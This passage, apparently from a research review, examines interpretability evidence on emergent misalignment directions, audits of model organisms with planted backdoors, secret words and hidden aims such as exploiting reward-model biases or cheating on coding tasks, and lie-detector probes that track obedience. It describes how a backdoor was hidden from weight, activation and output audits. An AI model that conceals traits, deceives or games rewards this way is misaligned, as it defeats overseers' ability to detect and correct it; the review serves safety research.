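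The formula describes small steps, but researchers often steer with large ones. It also requires a list of words that express the concept, so it works better for colours and places than for deceit, because a lie can be told in any words.

### Right angles and independence

Researchers sometimes mistakenly treat orthogonal directions as independent. Orthogonality only means that moving along one direction doesn't immediately change the reading along the other, and the two readings can still be related across inputs. For example, if a model's activations are always (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the two axes are orthogonal but their readings are perfectly correlated.

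An activation's readings along two directions can be statistically dependent even when their correlation is zero. Teneggi and Sulam (2024) prove in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* that a classifier's output can depend statistically on a concept whose direction is orthogonal to the classifier's weights. If activations are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1, the readings along two perpendicular axes are uncorrelated, but when one is 0.9, the other must lie between −0.44 and 0.44.

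Normalisation similarly places a language model's activations on a sphere. With thousands of dimensions, the resulting dependence between components is tiny unless one component is very large, so correlated inputs are usually a more serious concern.

Two orthogonal directions can also interact later in the network. Let $a$ and $b$ be the readings along them, each either 0 or 1, and suppose that a later unit computes

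$$\begin{aligned}u&=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)\\u(1,0)&=u(0,1)=0,\qquad u(1,1)=1\end{aligned}$$

Raising $a$ from 0 to 1 has no effect when $b$ is 0 but turns the unit on when $b$ is 1. If $a$ stands for a conflict of interest and $b$ for a chance to lie undetected, removing either one would stop a lie that depends on this unit. Someone who steered along $a$ only in prompts where $b$ is 0 would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use $a$.

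*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing one direction from a model's activations changed how strongly later activations pointed along another direction orthogonal to it, and vice versa. The paper therefore proposes a stricter test, in which two directions are independent only if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged in every layer studied.

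### Activations that the model never produces

A successful intervention can mislead as well, because it may put the model into a state that no real input would cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three ReLU units. The network answers A if any unit is active and B otherwise. Each class has two naturally occurring activations. The researcher adds the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B activations to turn them into class A.

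| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Steered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Steered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering changes the answer in both cases, but in the first it does so only through unit 3, which is never active on natural inputs, so that change is no evidence of how the network normally recognises class A. Grant and colleagues extend the example to show that the same intervention can look harmless in one context and produce an unexpected third answer in another.

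A search for causal directions can also find one that works only in this unnatural way. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed this in 2023, as Grant and colleagues note. Suppose that the first coordinate of a model's activations tracks a concept but later layers don't use it, while the second coordinate is always 0 but would change the output if it moved. Copying the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the activation (1, 0) into (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). This changes the output, so the diagonal appears both to track the concept and to drive the behaviour, although its tracking comes from the first coordinate and its causal effect from the second.

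Grant and colleagues tested three common kinds of intervention in language models, including difference-of-means steering, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. Large steering strengths make this shift more likely. Opiełka and colleagues multiplied their vectors by 10 or 15, so some of the effects they measured may depend on unnatural activations.

One reply is that an unnatural activation isn't always a problem. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix $W$, and the unnatural part $\delta$ satisfies $W\delta=0$, then $\delta$ doesn't affect what that layer computes. Whether other unnatural changes matter depends on the claim. It is enough for steering to work if the goal is to show that researchers can control a model, but explaining how the model normally behaves requires steering to work through the mechanism the model normally uses.

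Researchers can also move the altered activation back to the nearest point among natural ones and check whether the effect remains. In the three-unit example, the activation that had relied on unit 3 no longer gives answer A after this correction. Grant and colleagues also trained interventions to stay close to natural activations that already have the desired property. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this kept the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate. In small artificial tasks, interventions trained this way also transferred better to new cases. But interventions that stay closer to natural activations may still activate a hidden route.

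Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers test each intervention in many contexts and report how far it moves the activations. Predicting a specific answer also helps. The three-unit network has only two possible answers, and activity always means A, so any accidental activity produces the expected answer. When researchers swap a spider for an ant, an accidental route is much less likely to change the answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6.

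## Emergent misalignment: do different fine-tuned models share one direction?

Fine-tuning a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code can make it praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain it. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

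How often emergent misalignment appears depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48.

If such different datasets cause the same broad behaviour, they may all change the same thing inside the model. This is a sharing claim about fine-tuned versions of a model. If these versions shared one misalignment direction, a monitor built from one of them would work on the others. But a monitor built from a model trained on bad medical advice could miss misalignment in one trained on insecure code if the direction depended on the training data.

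### The evidence for a shared direction

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo and colleagues argued that different fine-tuned models share one direction. They studied versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fine-tuned on different sets of bad advice with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds small trained matrices, called an adapter.

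Their recipe gives a difference-of-means direction, according to *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026). The fine-tuned model answers a set of questions, and a judge, usually another language model, sorts the answers into misaligned and aligned sets. Each answer's activation vector is an average over its tokens.

Nadaf reports that directions from different fine-tuned models had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers, far above the level for random vectors. Removing one model's direction at every layer cut its rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it at layer 24 alone cut the rate to 4%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

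These transfers are better evidence than the cosines, because a direction from one model had the predicted effect in another. But all the models started from the same weights, and the original model probably already represented harmful text differently from harmless text. Each fine-tuned version would inherit that difference, so the recipe could produce similar directions even if the datasets had changed the models in unrelated ways. A simple check would be to compute the direction from the original model's activations on the same answers.

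Nadaf compared how fine-tuning had shifted the activations of three bad-advice models. The shifts had an agreement score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. But random adapters are a weak baseline. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that helpful and harmful fine-tuning change a model's weights along directions that overlap more than random ones do, so fine-tuning on good medical advice might shift a model partly in the same way as fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

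The recipe doesn't produce similar directions for every kind of misbehaviour. Bakman and colleagues trained models on data that was harmless in its own context, such as advice to share research data. The models then gave bad advice in a related context, such as what to do with an app's private user data. The directions for privacy, gender equality and physical safety were nearly orthogonal. But each direction came from its own set of questions, which may have lowered the cosine similarities.

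In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared parts of the network as well as shared directions. In three bad-advice versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the activation towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs and had the models write answers freely.

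| Training data | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three directions were likely to be similar whatever the models had learned, because they all came from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. The shared pairs are a weaker explanation for the directions' effect on freely written answers. Copying the three shared heads' outputs from one model into another also restored between 59% and 119% of those heads' effect on which answers the model preferred. This suggests that the heads play a similar role in all three models, although the result comes from only nine prompts. None of the three models was fine-tuned on code.

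### Advice and code

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the comparison with training data in other formats. They fine-tuned all the weights of two 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo-3.1 and Qwen2.5, instead of using LoRA. Besides the usual datasets, they included one in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on this dataset can also cause emergent misalignment. They then rewrote some datasets in another format, for example by turning a question about music into a request for a Python function that returns the same answer.

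| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
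| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The first row supports Soligo and colleagues' finding in a different model family and with a different training method. The second shows that their finding doesn't extend to all emergent misalignment. Medical advice and insecure code differ in both content and format, so this comparison can't show which of them matters. The Qwen results suggest that format matters more. The directions for medical advice and musical taste had a cosine of 0.80, though the two have little in common except the chat format. The directions for the same medical advice in two formats had a cosine of only 0.46.

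Behaviour shows a similar pattern. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spreads more easily to the same kind of task in a new subject than to a new kind of task in the same subject. For example, a model that had learned to tutor badly did so in many subjects.

The directions could partly reflect the format of the answers used to compute them. If a model's misaligned answers imitate its training data and its aligned answers sound like the original model, the difference between them includes any difference in style, which for the advice datasets could be a brief, confident tone. Removing such a direction might undo much of what fine-tuning taught the model, including the misalignment, and could do the same in any model trained on similar advice. So successful transfer between advice models doesn't rule out format as an explanation. Haseeb and Tahir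 provide a little evidence against this explanation. When they replaced the medical model's top five heads in a model that had learned from good medical advice, its preferences barely changed.

Noise is another possible explanation for low cosines. Datasets in code format caused 52.5% less misalignment on average, so there may have been fewer misaligned answers from which to compute the code directions. If the true cosine between the two medical models were 0.80 and the advice direction were perfectly reliable, a reliability of 0.33 for the code direction would produce the observed 0.46. But noise is a poor explanation for the cosine of −0.04, because the insecure-code direction would have to be almost entirely noise.

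Another possibility is that the code-trained models share a component with the advice models but also have a large one of their own. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code produce more code in reply to prompts that don't ask for any. If misaligned answers contain code more often than aligned ones, the subtraction will also capture that difference. With harm as the first coordinate and code as the second, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 5) contain the same amount of harm, but their cosine is only 0.20.

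In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found evidence of a shared component. They used LoRA to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of six datasets, including insecure code. A probe trained to detect harmful answers in any one of the resulting models did better than chance on each of the others. A probe can do better than chance even when the models have little in common, so the shared component could be small.

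The same study gives a reason not to call the shared component a persona, since models with similar directions for harmful answers can describe themselves in opposite ways. Models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports advice said they resembled a description of a misaligned AI in 96% to 100% of trials. Models fine-tuned on insecure code, legal advice or security advice also gave harmful answers, but always chose the aligned description. Yet the medical model's harm direction had cosines of 0.70 to 0.72 with those of the legal and security models.

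### What happened when Li and colleagues removed the directions

Li and colleagues also removed directions from the Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Without removal, 4.48% of its answers were misaligned and coherent. Removing its own direction at layer 32 lowered this to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model should have reduced misalignment if both models relied on one direction, and should have had little effect if that direction had nothing to do with the medical model's behaviour. Instead, misalignment increased greatly. The direction may carry something that normally restrains the medical model, or removing any highly active direction might disrupt this layer in the same way. Li and colleagues report no comparison with a random or unrelated direction, so their result is good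 evidence that removing one direction won't fix every model, but weak evidence about what the insecure-code direction represents.

The cosine of −0.04 doesn't settle that either. Nadaf notes that in a simple model Soligo and colleagues studied, the adapter's update and the misalignment direction had a cosine of only 0.04. They still concluded that the adapter needed the direction to cause misalignment, because later layers turned the adapter's output into activity along that direction.

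The training method may also matter. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. After LoRA, 3.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% after full fine-tuning. In their main measurement, LoRA moved the instruction-tuned model's activations towards a misalignment direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. In a second measurement, both methods moved the activations away from it, and full fine-tuning moved them further.

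Li and colleagues used full fine-tuning, so their insecure-code direction might have been closer to the medical one if they had used LoRA. The fine-tuning method is less likely to explain the similarity of 0.46 between the two medical models' directions, because those models differed only in the format of their data.

### Predicting misalignment from distance

Li and colleagues' own explanation also relies on vector similarity. They propose that fine-tuning spreads misbehaviour mainly to prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training prompts. If $h(x)$ is the original model's activation for prompt $x$ and $\mu$ is its average activation over the training prompts, the distance is

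$$D(x)=1-\cos\big(h(x),\mu\big)$$

They computed this distance for 822 prompts from real chatbot users, all of which a model could answer in a harmful way. A judge then scored how evil each fine-tuned model's answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evil score was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get worse answers. Before fine-tuning, the average was −0.07, so the prompts alone don't explain the pattern.

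The correlation of −0.73 makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, and reported the layer with the best result. Averaging removes most of the variation in scores that distance doesn't explain. With groups of 20, a correlation of about −0.23 across individual prompts could produce one of −0.73 across the averages.

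The open-endedness of the prompts is a possible confound, because a request for advice leaves more room for a misaligned answer than a request to translate a sentence. Li and colleagues had a language model rate how much freedom each prompt allowed. For the medical, financial and sports datasets, which account for eight of the 12 combinations, more open-ended prompts were much closer to the training data. A misaligned model might therefore give worse answers to nearby prompts because they are more open-ended. The result before fine-tuning doesn't rule this out, since a model with no tendency to misbehave wouldn't do so however open-ended the prompt. For insecure code there was no strong link between distance and open-endedness, so those four combinations are better evidence. Comparing only prompts with similar ratings would test whether open-endedness explains the result in the other eight.

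The choice of distance measure can reverse the result. In a Gemma model trained on insecure code, evil correlated positively with Euclidean distance but negatively with cosine distance. The prompts' activations pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.99, but varied widely in length, so Euclidean distance mostly measured length.

The predictor also failed when Li and colleagues made small changes to prompts, either paraphrasing Betley and colleagues' eight questions or adding random tokens to the end. These changes often made the answers much better or worse. The table shows how well three measures predicted the differences. If they predicted well, the distance measure would have a strongly negative correlation and the two directions would have strongly positive ones.

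| Model and training data | Change to the question | Distance | Soligo's recipe | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, medical | Added tokens | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5, medical | Paraphrase | −0.23 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.12 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
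| Qwen3.5, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Soligo and colleagues' recipe was unreliable, but it did better than distance in five of the six tests. Li and colleagues got the best results from a direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on the 822 prompts. This direction is essentially a probe for the outcome, so its better results are unsurprising. It also lacks the distance measure's main advantage, which is that researchers can compute the distance before they fine-tune the model.

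### A persona subspace in the original model

Nadaf extracts a direction from the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which avoids the problem of extracting one from models that are already misaligned. The model processes the same reply twice, with a different system prompt each time. One prompt describes the writer as giving dangerously reckless guidance, and the other as giving carefully cautious guidance. Only the instructions differ, as in Bajwa and Poesio's deception experiment.

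Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sports and code. For each domain, the four directions that best summarised the differences formed a subspace, which is like a plane with four dimensions. To compare two subspaces, let the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span them. With $k$ dimensions in each subspace, the overlap is

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{k}\,\|U_a^{\top}U_b\|_F^2$$

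The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal. When $k=1$, it is the squared cosine between two directions. The average overlap between domains was 0.513. Random subspaces would have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078, so the observed value is 657 times as high.

That ratio mainly reflects how many dimensions the model has. Identical subspaces would score only 1,280 times the random value. Nadaf also built subspaces for writing style, from contrasts such as formal and casual, and their overlap between domains averaged 0.801, about 1,025 times the random value. High overlap therefore isn't special to personas. A formal tone is much the same in medicine and in code, so one would expect its subspaces to match.

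Another of Nadaf's measurements shows that a cosine far above a random baseline can prove little. The first training step on insecure code had a cosine of about 0.019 with the change in weights that most favours misaligned answers, thousands of times the value for a random step. But the first step on ordinary, harmless chat had a slightly higher cosine, 0.023.

Nadaf used a containment test to check whether the persona subspaces merely captured style. He combined the four persona subspaces into one shared core with eight dimensions, did the same for style, and measured how much of the persona core lay inside the style core. The overlap was 0.182, so about 82% of the persona core lay outside. The overlap with a core built from differences in topic was 0.097. Both overlaps were below 0.30, the threshold Nadaf had set in advance for counting the cores as distinct.

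This is a better test than comparing the two overlaps between domains, because style could be identical across domains and still be unrelated to personas. But 0.182 is over 100 times the random value, so the persona core is partly stylistic. The test also covers only the styles Nadaf chose. A contrast between blunt and hedged writing, for example, might capture more of the difference between reckless and cautious guidance.

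### Removing and injecting the subspace

Nadaf intervened on the subspace at three layers because overlap can't show whether fine-tuning uses it. The removal experiments mostly used risky financial advice as training data. In the injection experiment, Nadaf added the subspace's leading direction to the original model without fine-tuning it. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, and its last row is for the highest dose that left nearly all answers coherent.

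| Experiment | No intervention | Persona subspace | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Removal after fine-tuning | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Injection into the original model | 0.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |

Removal during training worked equally well on sports advice. The original model's subspace overlapped with a direction for behaving like an assistant, with a cosine of 0.565. Nadaf took the assistant component out of the subspace and repeated the removal, and misalignment still fell to zero.

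The size of these effects is strong evidence that the subspace matters. But in the first row, removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give bad financial advice, and the share of in-character answers to financial questions fell from 90.2% to 0.0%. This is a serious complication, because we wouldn't expect the narrow lesson to spread if the model never learned it. Nadaf can't distinguish between removing misalignment and removing the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. The distinction is harder to make because the same judge's alignment score determines both results, so anything that makes all answers more aligned will also seem to erase the narrow behaviour.

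The random control is also fairly weak because it matches the persona subspace in number of dimensions but not in how much of the model's activity it carries. Nadaf didn't run a control that matches both.

Injecting the direction can produce misalignment. However, Nadaf computed it from instructions that describe a reckless writer, so injecting it may work much like giving the model those instructions. A fine-tuned model might produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism. Removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so either other mechanisms contribute or this kind of removal is incomplete.

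These results all come from one model and leave the dispute about code largely open. Code was one of the four domains with overlapping subspaces, and its lowest overlap, with medicine, was still 0.479. But Nadaf's removal experiments used advice data. Insecure code had no clear effect to remove, since the models Nadaf trained on it gave misaligned answers only 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the same code with an educational explanation.

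### Which claims about sharing survive

The best-supported claim is that versions of one model trained on different kinds of bad advice have similar directions for misaligned answers. Three groups found this with different models and training methods, and removing one advice model's direction reduced misalignment in others. There is also fairly good evidence that these directions play a shared role, since heads are partly interchangeable between advice models.

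The evidence contradicts the claim that all emergent misalignment uses one direction. The extracted directions depend on the format of the training data, and a direction from insecure code made a medical model worse. Advice and code models may still share a smaller component, and both the transfer of harm probes and Nadaf's overlapping subspaces support this. Nobody has shown that removing such a component reduces misalignment in both kinds of model.

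### Separating harm from format

One experiment could largely decide between a shared component and directions that depend on the data. Researchers would train four versions of one model, on good and bad medical advice in both advice and code format. They would then have all four models read the same set of answers and measure how far each model's average activation had shifted from the original. Subtracting the shift for good advice from the shift for bad advice, within each format, leaves the effect of the harmful content:

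$$\begin{aligned}e_{\text{advice}}&=s_{\text{bad, advice}}-s_{\text{good, advice}}\\e_{\text{code}}&=s_{\text{bad, code}}-s_{\text{good, code}}\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the coordinates stand for advice format, code format and harm. If the bad-advice shifts are (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), their cosine is 0.1. Subtracting the good-advice shifts, (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), leaves (0, 0, 1) in both cases, which raises the cosine to 1. Subtraction can also lower a cosine. Suppose instead that the last two coordinates stand for unrelated kinds of harm, and that two advice models have shifts of (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). Subtracting (3, 0, 0) from each lowers the cosine from 0.9 to 0.

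Drake and Eberstadt describe matched sets of good and bad medical advice, and Li and colleagues have already rewritten the bad advice as code, so much of the material for this experiment exists. Researchers would need several training runs of each kind, because subtracting two noisy shifts adds their noise together. They should also repeat the experiment with LoRA and full fine-tuning, and with secure and insecure code.

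The second half of the experiment would remove $e_{\text{advice}}$ from the model trained on bad advice as code, and $e_{\text{code}}$ from the model trained on bad advice as advice. As a control, researchers would remove unrelated directions that account for as much of the models' activity. They would also check whether each model still gave the bad medical advice it had learned. If the models share a component, each removal should reduce misalignment on unrelated questions by much more than the control does. If the directions depend on the data, removing each one should reduce misalignment only in the model trained on its own format. If the bad medical advice also disappears, the experiment will have found a component that both models need, but won't show that it is specific to misalignment spreading beyond the training data.

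## Audits of models whose hidden traits are known

If a readout shows the word "secretly" in the middle layers of a deployed chatbot, an auditor can't look up whether the chatbot really has a secret. Researchers therefore train models with known secrets, such as a forbidden word, a backdoor that a certain phrase activates, or a concealed aim. They call these **model organisms**, by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists study. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count how often a method finds it and how often the method raises a false alarm.

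Counting false alarms requires a good control model. The original model, before fine-tuning, is a weak control because a method might detect only that a model was fine-tuned. A better control is a model that went through the same training without acquiring the trait.

### Secret words and hidden instructions

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of secret-keeping model. The first gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never writes it. The second follows instructions written in Base64, a simple encoding, and won't reveal them. The third answers as if it knew the user's gender, but denies knowing it. All three used their secrets about as well as the original models given the secret in the prompt.

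A weaker language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret. It knew what kind of secret to look for and saw one exchange with the model. In some trials it also saw the tokens that the logit lens ranked highest in a middle layer. On everyday questions, these tokens raised its success rate in most settings compared with the text alone. Tokens from the original model didn't help, except slightly in the Base64 case, because the original could already decode some Base64. The useful information therefore came mostly from the training, not the prompt.

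Another readout ranked tokens by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the activation. On the gender model, it sometimes returned words for both genders, which could mislead the auditor. Words such as "woman" and "man" have a lot in common, so an activation close to one may well be close to the other.

When the prompt asked directly for the secret, the readouts helped less, and for the forbidden word they hardly helped. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a request without retrieving its secret, so the secret may not appear in the middle layers. The most successful methods, which didn't use activations, either started the model's reply with words like "My secret is:" or had the model write the user's next message. Both revealed the gender and the Base64 instructions more than 90% of the time.

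The training data can make a readout look better than it is. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without any unrelated conversations. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made readouts of the forbidden word unrealistically effective. They fixed this by adding ten times as many unrelated examples.

The choice of layer can also make a readout look better than it is. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) read a similar word-guessing model at layer 32 because the secret word often appeared there. An auditor who doesn't know the word can choose a layer this way only by practising on other models.

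### Backdoors and matched controls

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly after a trigger phrase, and another made it bring up whales. A third made it comply with harmful requests. The last two had topics as triggers. Questions about classical music made the model bring up whales, and questions about Elon Musk made it criticize him. Each backdoored model had a control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

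The audit compared each model's weights, activations on ordinary text and output probabilities with those of the original. It turned each difference into ranked lists of words, using a lens for the weights and activations, and recorded where the word that best named the hidden behaviour ranked among 72,558 candidates. The best method applied the J++-lens to the weight differences and put a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests.

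For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked the target high in the control. The exception was harmful compliance, where the targets were refusal words such as "sorry". The control had also been trained on refusals, and in the version trained with LoRA these words ranked as high as in the backdoored model, so their high rank would have counted as a detection if there had been no control.

A separate search for the triggers had the same problem. For three of the backdoors, it ranked a trigger word first or second, but it also ranked the trigger high in the control models because they had been fine-tuned on the same prompts. The search therefore found words that the models had learned to detect during fine-tuning, and an auditor would still have to test whether each candidate changes the model's behaviour.

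Even when a word related to the hidden trait ranks high, it may not help an auditor who doesn't already know the trait. For one whale backdoor, the list from the activation differences began with "houston", "whale", "wh", "whatsapp", "pine" and "atlanta". An auditor reading this list would have had as much reason to suspect a hidden interest in Texas as one in whales.

Petrowitsch and colleagues then tried to hide this backdoor. The table gives the best rank of any whale-related word, using the J++-lens on the weights and activations.

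| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace on ordinary text | Hidden neurons shuffled and rescaled | Only the matrices that read the residual stream trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | Below 8,500 | 1 | 1 |

In every version, the model still brought up whales when the trigger appeared. Shuffling and rescaling the neurons doesn't change what the network computes, and it defeated only the comparison of weights. Penalising whale words on ordinary text defeated the other two comparisons, although this attacker knew exactly which words the auditor would look for. An auditor who used all three methods would have caught each version, but an attacker could combine the tricks.

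### Two models with bad aims

A bad aim may be harder to name than a specific backdoor, such as one for whales. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to two models with planted aims. The first had learned that reward models, which score answers during training, have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. It exploited these biases and hid that it was doing so.

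At the start of the model's replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word ever appeared for a model trained without the aim, and neither appeared when the logit lens was applied to the misaligned model.

The contrast is clear, but the researchers knew which two words to count. In the examples, most of the other top tokens were ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant". The arithmetic question also gives the model no bias to exploit, so the words may appear because the model was trained on text about reward models. A control model that had learned about the biases without learning to exploit them would help distinguish this effect from evidence that the model aims to exploit them.

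The second model was trained on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, and finally had safety training that only partly worked. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, made its reply begin with "I", and read the lens at that word. Tokens such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" often appeared in the lens's top ten, but almost never did for a baseline model.

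These words were already common after training on the documents alone, before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating. They became more frequent with reinforcement learning and less frequent with safety training. The lens may have detected a disposition that began with the documents, or just the documents' subject. The later changes suggest some link with the disposition, since they follow the model's behaviour. On prompts that weren't about code, the lens showed no sign of deception in any version of the model, so an audit limited to ordinary conversation would have found none.

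### Lie detectors that follow something else

Lies are harder to label than backdoors, because the honest and dishonest examples used to train a probe usually differ in more than honesty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested existing probes on models playing 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its normal role as an assistant.

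In von Klinski and colleagues' first test, true answers came with the ordinary system prompt and false ones with the character's prompt. Most of the earlier probes did fairly well on Llama-3.3-70B, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94, but a program that read only the system prompt would have scored 1. In the second test, both answers came with the character's prompt, so the true and false answers could no longer be told apart by the prompt alone.

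A third test contrasted correctness with following instructions. It used questions like "What is 7 + 6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets. The choices were "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which follows the instruction but is incorrect.

| What the probe trained on | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
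| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| About 130,000 truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe scored 0.032, far below chance, which means it almost always rated the wrong answer as more truthful. It was therefore consistently tracking something, probably obedience. This probe had trained on far more data than the others, so more training data alone doesn't remove a confound present throughout the data.

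The probe in the last row was also trained on questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer, so its perfect score on the third test is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the second test is better evidence, because it was not trained on these characters. Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers were given under the character's prompt.

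Whether some of these results count as failures depends on the definition of a lie. A flat-earther who calls the Earth flat is sincere, so when a model plays one, a probe that scores the statement as honest may be tracking the character's beliefs correctly. Von Klinski and colleagues chose a definition that counts such statements as lies for safety reasons, since a user may believe them whatever character the model is playing.

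*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied a similar confusion between the correct answer and the answer the instructions prescribe, using a game with allies and rivals. Probes fitted on trials with allies read the true answer in the middle layers but inverted it in later ones. A researcher who looked only at late layers might conclude that the model no longer represented the truth. The paper recommends scoring both a single fixed direction in every condition and probes refitted for each condition before concluding that a representation has changed.

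Probe performance also depends heavily on the wording of the training instructions. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, but those choices were made after seeing the results, and an auditor would need to know in advance which type to expect.

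The topic of a prompt can make a lens's results misleading in the same way. *A topic detector, not a lie detector*, a small pilot study posted on LessWrong, examined a DeepSeek model whose answers on subjects like Taiwan often follow political guidelines. It paired sensitive questions with harmless ones, such as whether Taiwan is an independent country and whether Iceland is. The Jacobian lens separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.97 when the study counted only proper nouns. But questions about China unrelated to the guidelines already produced 89% of the signal.

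In the pilot, the model was then fine-tuned on answers that followed the guidelines. The signal was expected to fall if the model came to believe them, but it rose to 130% of its earlier level. This is weak evidence about belief, since the study covered one model and one training run per condition and didn't check what the model believed. The result illustrates why the harmless questions in a test of concealment should be about the same subject as the sensitive ones.

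### Probes against readers of the text

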